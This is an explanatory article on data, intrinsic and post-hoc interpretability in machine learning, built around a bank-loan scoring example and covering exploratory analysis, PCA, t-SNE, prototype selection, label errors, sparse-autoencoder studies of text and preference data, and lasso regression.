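# Data, intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability in machine learning

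## The three categories and where they come from

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which a person can understand a dataset, a model built from it, or the model's outputs. One common way to sort interpretability methods is by when they are applied. The three groups are usually called data, intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability. Data methods examine the data before training, intrinsic methods constrain the model's design so that a person can understand it directly, and post-hoc methods analyse the model after training.

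Much of the demand for such methods comes from settings where a prediction determines a decision about a person. The survey *Machine Learning Interpretability* (Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso, 2019) gives the example of a bank whose model rejects a loan application. The applicant will probably want to know the main reasons, or at least what would have to change for the loan to be approved. In a legal dispute, the bank might have to list every factor. The bank also has a duty not to discriminate, so it needs a way to check that its model doesn't.

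### What a supervised model is

Suppose the bank scores applications from three facts: the applicant's annual income, existing debt, and years in the current job. These are the features, the input variables that the model uses. The bank's records also show how past loans ended, and that outcome is the label. Let it be 100 where the borrower repaid and 0 where the borrower did not. Supervised learning means building a model from examples of this kind, in which features and label appear together. The model itself is a rule for getting from the features to an estimate of the label. One very simple rule, with invented figures and with income and debt in thousands of euros, is

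$$\text{score} = 30 + 1\times\text{income} - 2\times\text{debt} + 3\times\text{years}.$$

The numbers 30, 1, −2 and 3 are the model's parameters. An applicant who earns 40,000, owes 15,000 and has spent two years in the job scores 30 + 40 − 30 + 6 = 46. If the bank requires a score of at least 50, it turns this applicant down.

Nobody at the bank chose the 30 or the −2. They came out of training, a search for the parameters that bring the scores of past borrowers as close as possible to their labels. For a linear model like this one, the standard measure of closeness is the sum of squared errors,

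$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-\hat{y}_i\right)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of past borrower $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the score that the formula gives that borrower, and $n$ is the number of past borrowers. Someone who scored 46 and repaid adds (100 − 46)² = 2,916 to the total. Someone with the same score who defaulted adds 46² = 2,116. Training picks the parameters with the smallest total. The bank then compares the model's predictions with the known outcomes of loans that played no part in training, and if the match is good enough it applies the model to new applicants, a phase that Google's *What is (supervised) machine learning?* calls inference.

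A loan officer can follow this model without help. Each additional year in the job adds 3 points, whatever the applicant earns or owes. The rejected applicant is 4 points short and could gain them by paying off 2,000 of debt.

If the bank replaced the formula with a neural network, the loan officer could not understand the model by reading its parameters. A network passes its inputs through layers of units, and each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a non-linear function to the sum. Even a small network, with the same three features, two layers of 50 units and a single output, has 2,801 parameters (200 in the first layer, 2,550 in the second and 51 at the output). Income enters through 50 separate weights, and the effect of each on the score depends on the other features and the later layers. An extra year in the job might raise one applicant's score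 and lower another's. Networks in practical use are far larger. According to the chapter *Methods Overview* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretability, a single prediction can involve up to millions of multiplications, which no person could trace.

Models like this are black boxes, but size is not the only cause. PHG Foundation's *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a report on medical uses of machine learning, defines black-box models as those whose workings are "either unknown to the observer or known but uninterpretable". The first half of that definition covers secrecy. Carvalho and colleagues cite COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk posed by people accused or convicted of crimes, whose biased decisions were harder to audit because the software was proprietary. By this definition, the bank's four-parameter formula is also a black box to an applicant who is not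 allowed to see it.

### Understanding before, during and after

Data interpretability means understanding what the data contain before anyone trains a model. The bank might check how many past borrowers defaulted, whether the records include enough people who had just changed jobs, and whether a debt of zero means no debt or a blank field on the form. The main method is exploratory data analysis, which means summarising and plotting data to find patterns and anomalies that suggest hypotheses to test later. *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents* (2026) traces this idea to the statistician John Tukey's work of 1977.

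Intrinsic interpretability means understanding how a model works by reading the model itself, which is possible when its designers have kept it simple or structured enough. Examples are the bank's formula and lasso regression, a linear model whose training penalises large parameters so that features which contribute little drop out of the formula.

Post-hoc interpretability is understanding gained by applying a separate method to a trained model. People typically use it to find out why the model gave a particular output. LIME fits a small, readable model to the original model's outputs for inputs close to the one being explained. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for that input and an average output among the input's features.

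The timing determines what evidence a method has to work with. Before training there is no model to inspect, so plotting the data can't show the bank whether its eventual model will give debt a lot of weight. With a readable model, the formula people read is the calculation that produces the score. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second calculation, so someone has to check its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computes.

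Two further distinctions appear in nearly every account of the subject. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as the applicant's 46, while a global one concerns the model's behaviour as a whole, such as how much income matters across all applicants. A model-agnostic method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas a model-specific method needs the internals of a particular kind of model, such as the weights of a neural network. These choices are in principle independent of each other and of timing, but some combinations are more common in practice. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for models that analyse tissue images, finds that most of these methods are post hoc, model-specific and local.

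### How the division took shape

An early version of the three-part scheme appears in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial that Been Kim of Google Brain and Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard prepared for the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning. They sorted methods by whether they apply before, during or after model building. The "before" group contains visualisation and exploratory data analysis. The "during" group contains rule-based models, models that treat each feature separately, models that reason from similar past cases, and models with constraints such as sparsity (using few features or few non-zero parameters). The "after" group contains sensitivity analysis (changing the input a little and observing the output), simple models trained to mimic complex ones, and studies of the hidden layers of neural networks.

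On the slide after the three headings, Kim and Doshi-Velez cautioned that the categories are "not mutually exclusive" and that the list of literature is not exhaustive. They were especially wary of the middle category. Early in the tutorial they had the audience trace inputs through a decision tree by hand, clapping or stomping according to the branch they reached, and then showed larger and larger trees until the exercise became hopeless. Even a model of a readable type can therefore be unreadable. They proposed aiming to know enough about a model for the task at hand, without expecting to understand every part of it.

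Carvalho and colleagues named the three stages pre-model, in-model and post-model. They tied the first to the phrase "data interpretability" and included exploratory techniques in it, from descriptive statistics to clustering. Their next criterion is the more familiar distinction between intrinsic and post hoc, which they take from Molnar's book. They equate in-model with intrinsic and post-model with post hoc, so the three-part division is, in effect, the two-part one with a data stage placed in front. The data and intrinsic categories already overlap in the survey, which lists sparsity both as a property that helps people understand data and as a constraint that makes a model intrinsically interpretable.

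A practitioners' series on the website Towards Data Science used the same three stages, with one part each on the stages before, during and after modelling. Its third part, *The How of Explainable AI* (2019), appeared within days of the survey's publication. *Explainable artificial intelligence*, a later review in the journal *Artificial Intelligence Review*, grouped its methods in the same way.

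Ali, Abuhmed and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, changed the scheme more. Their review, which draws on 410 articles published between 2016 and 2022, has four axes: data explainability, model explainability, post-hoc explainability, and the assessment of explanations. The fourth covers the tests and measures for judging what the other three produce. They list questions for each of those three. The data questions include how the information is distributed and which portions of it matter most. The model questions concern which factors the system considers or ignores, and the post-hoc questions concern the reason for a prediction and whether anything could change the outcome.

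Ali and colleagues also match the categories to different audiences. They argue that developers gain more from understanding a model's internal workings and how it uses the data, while domain experts and end users mostly want to know why the model produced a particular result. That is a plausible reason for keeping the categories apart, though the bank example suggests this is only a tendency, since a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has good reason to ask about the data.

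The division remains in use. Politecnico di Torino's *XAI taxonomy* (2024), a set of course slides, classifies explanations by the step of the machine-learning pipeline they belong to. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies from a publicly funded German project, lists intrinsic, post-hoc and data-related explainability. It adds a type for large language models because the justifications these models write for their own outputs can sound plausible without reflecting what happened inside. The guide's data category is no longer confined to the stage before the model is built, since it includes tracing which data points most influenced an existing model.

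Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines data interpretability, model interpretability and post-hoc interpretability separately, but as roles that one procedure can combine. On this account, LIME involves post-hoc interpretability but not model interpretability. It also involves data interpretability, because someone has to put the features into a form that people can read before LIME fits its small model.

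| Source | Data | Model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Doshi-Velez | before building any model | building a new model | after building a model |
| Carvalho and colleagues | pre-model | in-model | post-model |
| *Explainable artificial intelligence* | pre-modeling explainability | interpretable model | post-modeling explainability |
| Ali and colleagues | data explainability | model explainability | post-hoc explainability |
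| TRAIBER.NRW | data-related explainability | model-intrinsic explainability | model-agnostic explainability (post hoc) |
| Zhong | interpretability of data | interpretability of a model | post-hoc interpretability |
| *Methods Overview* | (no category) | interpretability by design | post-hoc interpretability |

Authors disagree about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean, as they do about the names of the stages. Carvalho and colleagues use the two words interchangeably. Ali and colleagues connect interpretability with developers who look into a model and explainability with end users who need to trust it. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) reserves interpretability for insight into data and explainability for insight into models. Because these distinctions differ, the two words are best read as synonyms except where an author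 separates them.

### Leaving the data out

Molnar's book, in the last row of the table, is one of several sources with no data category. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) and the pathology review also divide methods only into intrinsic and post hoc. There is a decent argument for leaving out data. If interpretability is a property of models, a histogram of applicants' incomes belongs to statistics, because it doesn't explain any model's behaviour. The balance of research effort also supports leaving it out. In 2019 Towards Data Science described the first two stages as relatively minor areas of interest, with most researchers in the field working on post-hoc explanation.

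A two-part scheme can include methods for studying data but classify them oddly. One technique picks out "prototypes", data points that represent a dataset well, and "criticisms", points that the prototypes represent badly. Kim and Doshi-Velez place this technique before model building. *Methods Overview* lists prototypes and criticisms among the post-hoc methods, even though finding them requires no model.

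The more serious loss concerns patterns that a model reproduces correctly from its data but that still mislead. Kim and Doshi-Velez open with a well-known case from the 1990s, in which researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of the resulting rules was that asthma lowers the risk. The records did contain that pattern, because doctors thought asthmatic patients were in particular danger and treated them aggressively. Reading the model reveals the rule, but even a perfectly faithful account of the model would not show that the rule came from how the hospital treated the patients in the data.

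Some questions are primarily about the data. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) gives the example "Why are most successful applicants male?", which is first about the world the records describe, and only then about a model. Molnar's chapter makes a related point. Anyone who interprets a model in place of the data has to assume that the model's structure reflects the world, and must justify that assumption separately.

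The bank could make the same mistake as the hospital. Suppose that for years its loan officers lent to people new in their jobs only when a relative guaranteed the loan. The relatives covered any missed payments, so nearly all of these loans were repaid. A model trained on the records might then give years in the job a parameter of −3 where the bank would have expected about +3, and new applicants with short tenure and no guarantor would get scores that were too high. The −3 would be visible in the formula. If the model were a neural network, an accurate post-hoc explanation would likewise list the applicant's short time in the job as a factor that raised the score. Neither the formula nor the explanation would include the guarantor, because none of the three features records one. Anyone who read the loan files before training would see that these loans had guarantors.

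## Data interpretability: studying the data before training a model

An analyst can read a few dozen loan files, but needs the counts and plots of exploratory data analysis to study 10,000. Tukey's 1977 book *Exploratory Data Analysis* distinguished this practice from confirmatory statistics, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance. Much of what analysts find through exploratory analysis is mistakes in the data.

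### From summary statistics to subgroups

Suppose that the bank's past borrowers repaid 9,000 loans and defaulted on 1,000 (these figures are invented, like the scoring formula). The analyst first computes each feature's minimum, maximum, mean, median (the middle value when all are in order) and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The largest income in the file is 4,100,000 euros because a clerk typed 41,000.00 without the decimal point. This error raises the mean income by about 400 euros but barely changes the median, which is why it is useful to look at both.

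Missing values can be informative. The debt field is blank in 1,200 records, and 18% of those borrowers defaulted, compared with 9% of the rest, perhaps because people with heavy debts preferred not to state them. Analysts often fill such gaps with the average debt, which would erase this pattern. Zeros can also stand for missing values. If one branch has no blanks but three times as many zero debts as any other, its clerks were probably typing 0 for "unknown".

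A histogram shows how a feature is distributed, with a bar for the number of records in each range of values. The histogram of incomes has a large hump near 36,000 euros and a small one near 3,000. The twelvefold difference suggests that some clerks entered monthly instead of annual pay. The mean and variance would not have revealed this pattern.

Then come relations between features, and between each feature and the label. The usual summary is the correlation coefficient,

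$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the means of the two quantities. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0 when there is no straight-line relation. Say the file has a fourth column, the number of times the bank telephoned the customer. Of the 1,000 defaulters, 960 received at least one call; of the 9,000 who repaid, only 180 did. The correlation between receiving a call and defaulting is 0.89, far higher than anything income or debt can offer. A result this good should worry the analyst, and a question to the collections department settles the matter: staff start calling after the first missed payment. The column records what happened after the loan decision.

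Practitioners call this fault leakage, and the usual accuracy check does not catch it. The rule "a call means default" is right for 97.8% of the old loans, and it would do about as well on old loans held back from training, because they have the same column. But no new applicant has received a call yet, so the rule would approve everybody.

Correlations can also mislead without any fault in the records. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small datasets, now known as Anscombe's quartet, to persuade colleagues who thought of calculations as exact and of graphs as rough. Each set has eleven points, and the summaries agree almost perfectly:

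| Summary | Value in all four sets |
|---|---|
| mean of x | 9 |
| variance of x | 11 |
| mean of y | 7.50 |
| variance of y | about 4.125 |
| correlation | 0.816 |
| best-fitting line | y = 3.00 + 0.500x |

The four datasets look very different when plotted. In the first, the points scatter around a rising line. In the second, they lie on a smooth curve, so a straight line is the wrong model. In the third, ten points lie on a line and one outlier tilts the fit. In the fourth, ten points share the value x = 8 and one sits at x = 19, so the slope depends entirely on that one point. A later collection, the Datasaurus dozen, shows the same effect with thirteen datasets of 142 points each, one of which forms a dinosaur.

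Last, the analyst splits the data into subgroups. Judged by years in the job alone, customers with less than two years look like the bank's safest, because 3% of them defaulted, compared with 10.8% of everyone else. That impression changes once the analyst adds a column for guarantors from the loan files.

| | With guarantor | Without guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Under two years in the job | 1,000 loans, 3% default | no loans |
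| Two years or more | 500 loans, 4% default | 8,500 loans, 11.2% default |

Guaranteed loans do well regardless of the borrower's tenure. The empty cell matters more because the records contain no evidence about how newcomers without a guarantor repay, and no choice of model can make up for the missing evidence.

Anyone who explores a dataset through enough plots will find apparent patterns, some of which may be due to chance. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and even if no two features were related, nine or ten pairs on average would pass the usual 5% significance test. A pattern found this way is a hypothesis, and testing it requires data that wasn't used to find it.

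### Compressing many features into two

Plotting every pair of 20 features takes 190 scatter plots, which few people would study carefully, and some datasets have thousands of features. Analysts therefore compress the features into two or three new ones that fit on a single plot. The oldest method in wide use is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most.

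The analyst first standardises each feature, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Without this step the units would decide the result, since income in euros varies by tens of thousands and years in the job by ten or so. Let $X$ be the table of standardised values, with one row for each of $n$ borrowers, and let $C = X^{\top}X/(n-1)$ be the matrix of correlations between features. The first principal component is the direction

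$$w_1=\arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1} w^{\top}Cw,$$

that is, the weights of total length 1 for which the weighted sum of features has the greatest variance. The second component maximises the same quantity among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The solutions are the eigenvectors of $C$, the vectors for which $Cw=\lambda w$, and each $\lambda$ is the variance along its direction.

If income and debt have a correlation of 0.6, the first component weights both by 0.707 and has variance 1.6, while the second weights them by 0.707 and −0.707 and has variance 0.4. The first component measures the overall size of a person's finances, and the second contrasts income with debt. A plot of the first component alone would keep 1.6/2 = 80% of the total variance.

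The discarded fifth may be the part the bank needs, since whether someone can repay depends on income relative to debt. PCA doesn't use the label, so a direction with high variance may be useless for prediction. Components also become harder to interpret when there are many features. A component that mixes 40 features with different weights is precisely defined but has no obvious name.

PCA can only draw straight axes through the data. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, gives up on axes and tries to keep neighbours together. For each data point $x_i$ it turns distances into probabilities of being a neighbour,

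$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)},$$

and it averages the two directions into a single $p_{ij}$ for each pair, scaled so that all of them sum to 1. The positions $y_i$ on the plot have neighbour probabilities too, from a curve with a longer tail:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}.$$

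The algorithm then moves the points in the plot to minimise $\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. The user sets the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count as close, and the algorithm picks each width $\sigma_i$ to match it.

Most misreadings of these plots follow from the formulas. The widths adapt to each point's surroundings, so a tight cluster and a loose one look alike. The sum also weights the two kinds of error unequally. A pair of true neighbours placed far apart ($p=0.01$, $q=0.001$) adds 0.023 to the sum. A distant pair placed close together ($p=0.001$, $q=0.01$) contributes a slightly negative term, and this error raises the total only because the $q$ values must sum to 1. The sum therefore only weakly constrains where whole clusters sit relative to each other.

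Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, showed that t-SNE plots can mislead, using artificial data whose true shape they knew. Clusters with very different spreads appeared about the same size. The gaps between clusters reflected the true distances only at some settings. Points from a single random cloud with 100 dimensions formed convincing clumps when the perplexity was low. So a single t-SNE plot is not reliable evidence of a cluster's size, its distance from another cluster, or even its existence. A group that persists across many settings is worth checking in the original features.

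Biologists routinely measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and then plot the cells in two dimensions. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that so large a reduction must distort the data badly. For example, four cells that all differ from one another by the same amount cannot be plotted accurately, because at most three points in a plane can be equally far apart. Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant, and by their measures the elephant preserved the structure of the data about as well as the standard plots did. They conclude that such plots do more harm than good in exploration. That seems too strong when an analyst treats a cluster in the plot as a reason to investigate further, but it is fair when the cluster is published as a finding.

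### Typical examples and the exceptions

Instead of plotting a dataset, people can look at a few of its real records, chosen as prototypes, which are typical of the data, or criticisms, which are the exceptions. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, argue that people need both, because someone who sees only typical cases over-generalises from them. Their method, MMD-critic, is named after the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections differ.

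The measure needs a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that is large for similar examples and near zero for dissimilar ones. For $n$ data points $x_i$ and $m$ prototypes $z_j$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j).$$

The first term depends only on the data. Jitkrittum (2017), in journal-club slides of the same title, calls the other two relevancy and redundancy. A good set of prototypes is similar to the data as a whole, but its members are not similar to one another. MMD-critic builds the set greedily, each time adding the example that lowers the discrepancy most. Under certain conditions on the kernel, the greedy method is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible objective value.

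To choose criticisms, the method computes at each data point the difference between its average similarity to the data and its average similarity to the prototypes:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}k(x,z_j).$$

The prototypes over- or under-represent points where $f$ is far from zero. The method picks these points greedily too, with a bonus for variety so that it doesn't select many similar ones.

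Suppose a dataset contains ten applicants: four office workers, four civil servants and two self-employed people. The kernel is 1 for two people with the same occupation and 0 otherwise. The first prototype is an office worker, though a civil servant would do equally well. The second is a civil servant, which gives an MMD² of 0.06, compared with 0.26 for a self-employed person and 0.56 for another office worker. With these two prototypes, $f$ is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for office workers and civil servants and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for self-employed people, so the first criticism is a self-employed person.

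On photographs of two dog breeds, the prototypes were ordinary portraits, while the criticisms included dogs in costume, dogs in motion and a black-and-white picture. Kim and colleagues then tested whether such a selection helps people. Participants saw six groups of animals, such as kinds of fox, and had to assign a new picture to the right one. Jitkrittum reproduces the results:

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
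|---|---|---|
| prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| all the images | 56% | 1.86 |
| a random selection | 55% | 1.31 |

Strikingly, people did no better when they saw every image than when they saw a small random sample. The advantage of adding criticisms is much less certain. The study, which Kim and colleagues called a pilot, had four participants, and accuracy varied widely (a standard deviation of 41 percentage points with prototypes only). No condition combined prototypes with randomly chosen extra images, so the study can't separate the value of criticisms from the value of some variety.

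### Wrong labels and missing documentation

All of this takes the labels on trust. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked them in ten of the most widely used test sets, the collections on which researchers measure how good their models are. Nobody could check all of those labels by hand, so a statistical method called confident learning first picked out the suspicious ones. It uses a trained model's predictions on examples that the model hasn't seen. It estimates from these how often each class gets mistaken for each other class, and hence how many errors to expect. Then it ranks the examples by the margin

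$$\hat{p}(\text{given label})-\max_{\text{other labels}}\hat{p}(\text{other label}).$$

If a picture is labeled "cheetah" and the model assigns 5% probability to cheetah and 90% to tiger, the margin is −0.85 and the picture goes near the top of the list.

Five crowd workers then independently reviewed each suspicious example. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a random sample of the suspicious examples. On average, they confirmed 51% of the suspected errors, so the algorithm alone would not have been a reliable way to identify errors.

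| Test set | Contents | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
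| QuickDraw | doodles | 10.12% |

The average error rate of 3.3% is a lower bound because the workers checked only the examples that the algorithm had flagged. Experts also examined 1,000 ImageNet pictures that it had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of them. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimate that the true rate for ImageNet is closer to 20%. That estimate includes pictures where the given label was right but a second label also fitted. These made up more than half of the problem pictures, and only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures had a plainly better label.

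When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels of ImageNet's test pictures, the overall ranking of 34 image models barely changed. But on the mislabelled pictures alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The large models had become better at reproducing the annotators' systematic mistakes. If 9% of the test pictures had correctable errors, instead of the actual 2.9%, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A company with messier data than ImageNet could easily pick the wrong model by comparing models on uncorrected labels.

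A dataset's records may not show who collected them, why, or whether the people in them agreed to it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the ones that accompany electronic components. In it, the dataset's creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what uses suit it, and who distributes and maintains it. A datasheet for the loan records could have stated that the call log starts after a missed payment, and that officers demanded guarantors from newcomers. This depends on the creators knowing these things and being willing to write them down.

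### Text collections too large to read

Text has no columns to plot, so researchers must first create them. Language models can turn a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, but people can't interpret the individual numbers. Much recent work therefore adds a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activity from a long list of features. Only a few features may be active at once, so each tends to correspond to a concept people can name. Each feature can then become a column. One column might be "mentions being surprised", with a value for every text.

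*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) uses such columns to look for properties of text that predict an outcome, such as which headlines get clicks. In its method, HypotheSAEs, a sparse autoencoder first learns features from text embeddings. A lasso regression then selects the features that best predict the outcome. Finally, a language model compares texts in which a selected feature is active with texts in which it isn't, and describes the difference. In the headline data, expressions of surprise were associated with more engagement and questions to the reader with less. In speeches to the US Congress, criticism of tax breaks for the wealthy predicted that the speaker was a Democrat.

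The third step can go wrong, because the words may not match the feature. Movva and colleagues bound the damage. Let $Z$ be 1 when the feature is active in a text and 0 otherwise, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the concept in the verbal description is present, and let the outcome $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. The predictive power of the feature is $S(Z)=|\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=0]|$, the gap in average outcome between texts with and without it. Then

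$$S(\hat{Z})\ \ge\ S(Z)-\frac{1-\min\{\text{recall},\text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\Pr[Z=0]\}}.$$

Recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Suppose a feature is active in 5% of headlines and separates them by 0.30, with recall 0.90 and precision 0.85. The fraction is then about 0.16, so the description must separate the headlines by at least 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, just under half of the feature's separation. On three real datasets, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for the rival methods.

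Subgroups matter for text as much as for loans, because a difference between two sets of documents can reverse within a single period or policy area. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the selection step to account for known facts about the documents, such as their period or policy area.

The same approach works on the preference data used to train chatbots, in which people see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to describe how the two answers differ in seven such datasets. It separates measurable preferences, the ways in which paired answers vary, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict people's choices. If both answers are always equally formal, a model can't learn anything about formality from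 the data. Developers can look for this kind of gap, like the bank's empty cell, before they pay anyone to compare answers.

Some of the preferences were alarming. On LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, answers that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, and the unsafe answer often won. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, people preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix such datasets, apparently without knowing that they conflict. The analysis used only 32 features per dataset, with about four active for a given pair of answers, but these features still achieved 67% of a black-box model's improvement over guessing in predicting preferences.

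For one training set, researchers followed a pattern from the data all the way to the model. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the prompts and answers with which developers had turned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, into the chatbot Tulu-3. They ran 10,000 of these pairs through a different and larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which features of its sparse autoencoder were active in each text. The autoencoder had 65,536 features, and some 61,500 of them already had a short verbal label. Then they looked for features that occur together more often than chance would allow, using a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

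$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}.$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts with feature $i$ and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both. The score is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always appear together. If one feature occurs in 4% of texts, another in 2% and both in 1.8%, the score is 0.78. The method keeps only pairs whose labels differ in meaning, because links like the one between "dog" and "pet" are already obvious.

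In one of the pairs, prompts containing mathematics, lists or LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) tended to have answers that activated a feature for "hope". This made no sense until Jiang and colleagues read the texts and found maths answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote them. A language model that the team asked to find correlations in the same data had missed this one.

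To test whether Tulu-3 had picked up the habit, the team generated new mathematics and programming problems, with one part or several, and with or without a character in a story. Tulu-3 produced the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a character, and the habit also spread to some programming questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from the same family without the Tulu training, never produced it.

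An analyst can discover only what the autoencoder has a feature for. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The large autoencoder recovered the planted patterns, while a language model reading the same texts found them only in some shuffles of the data. A smaller autoencoder with about 16,000 features recovered none, probably because it often lacked the relevant features. For example, none of its feature labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". Still, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these tools are better at finding concepts nobody had thought of than at acting on known ones.

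These methods all run on a trained network, but they belong here because they use it to describe the data, and it need not be the model that someone is going to build or explain. The same is true of the search for label errors, which also ran on a trained network, and of MMD-critic, which used an image network to measure similarity between dog photographs. The drawback is that the trained network's errors become errors in the description of the data. Researchers also apply sparse autoencoders to the model under study, which is post-hoc work.

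### What the data cannot settle

Even with good tools, studying the data can show only what a model could learn from them, not whether a particular model learned it. Jiang and colleagues found the "hope" pattern in the training data, but they had to run Tulu-3 to find out that it had learned the phrase and that programming questions also triggered it. The 34 image models were all trained on ImageNet, yet they differed widely in how much they reproduced its annotators' mistakes.

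Movva, Milli and colleagues tested how the LMArena votes affect a model by training models themselves. They trained a reward model, which learns to predict which answer people will prefer, on the votes. It scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing scores 25%, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. They then reversed up to 1,000 of the votes in which people had most clearly chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal, and trained again. Accuracy on the safety test rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other skills. This is good evidence that the votes caused the problem, but it required training new models. Methods that trace an output back to training examples also need a trained model.

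The bank is in the same position with its newcomers. In the loan records, no newcomer ever borrowed without a guarantor, so any score for a newcomer without one is an extrapolation. The extrapolation depends on the form of the model. A linear formula applies the same weights to everyone, while a neural network might produce almost any score for applicants unlike those in its training data. The bank has to examine the model to find out how it will score this applicant.

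## Lasso regression: a model made readable by dropping features

Examining a linear model means reading its coefficients, the parameters that multiply the features, such as the 3 that multiplies years in the job in the bank's original formula. A coefficient is how much the prediction changes when its feature rises by one unit and the model's other features stay fixed. Its value depends on what those other features are. For example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency (Lipton, 2016, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*).

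Three coefficients are easy to read, but a bank might have 300 features, and least squares (training on squared errors alone) would give nearly all of them a non-zero coefficient. Statisticians already had two ways of dealing with this. Best-subset selection searches for the few features that predict best together, but a small change in the data can produce a very different subset. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, which makes them more stable but leaves every feature in the model. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", in an attempt to get short models that were more stable than those from best-subset selection.

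### Why some coefficients become exactly zero

The lasso chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\lVert y-X\beta\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1,\qquad\text{where}\quad \lVert\beta\rVert_1=\sum_j|\beta_j|.$$

Here $X$ is the table of features and $y$ the list of labels, both with their means subtracted. The first term is half the sum of squared errors. The second penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, with a weight $\lambda$ that the analyst sets. With $\lambda=0$ the result is ordinary least squares. Tibshirani's paper instead puts an upper limit on $\sum_j|\beta_j|$, which is equivalent. As with PCA, analysts usually standardise the features first, because otherwise the penalty on each feature's coefficient would depend on the feature's units.

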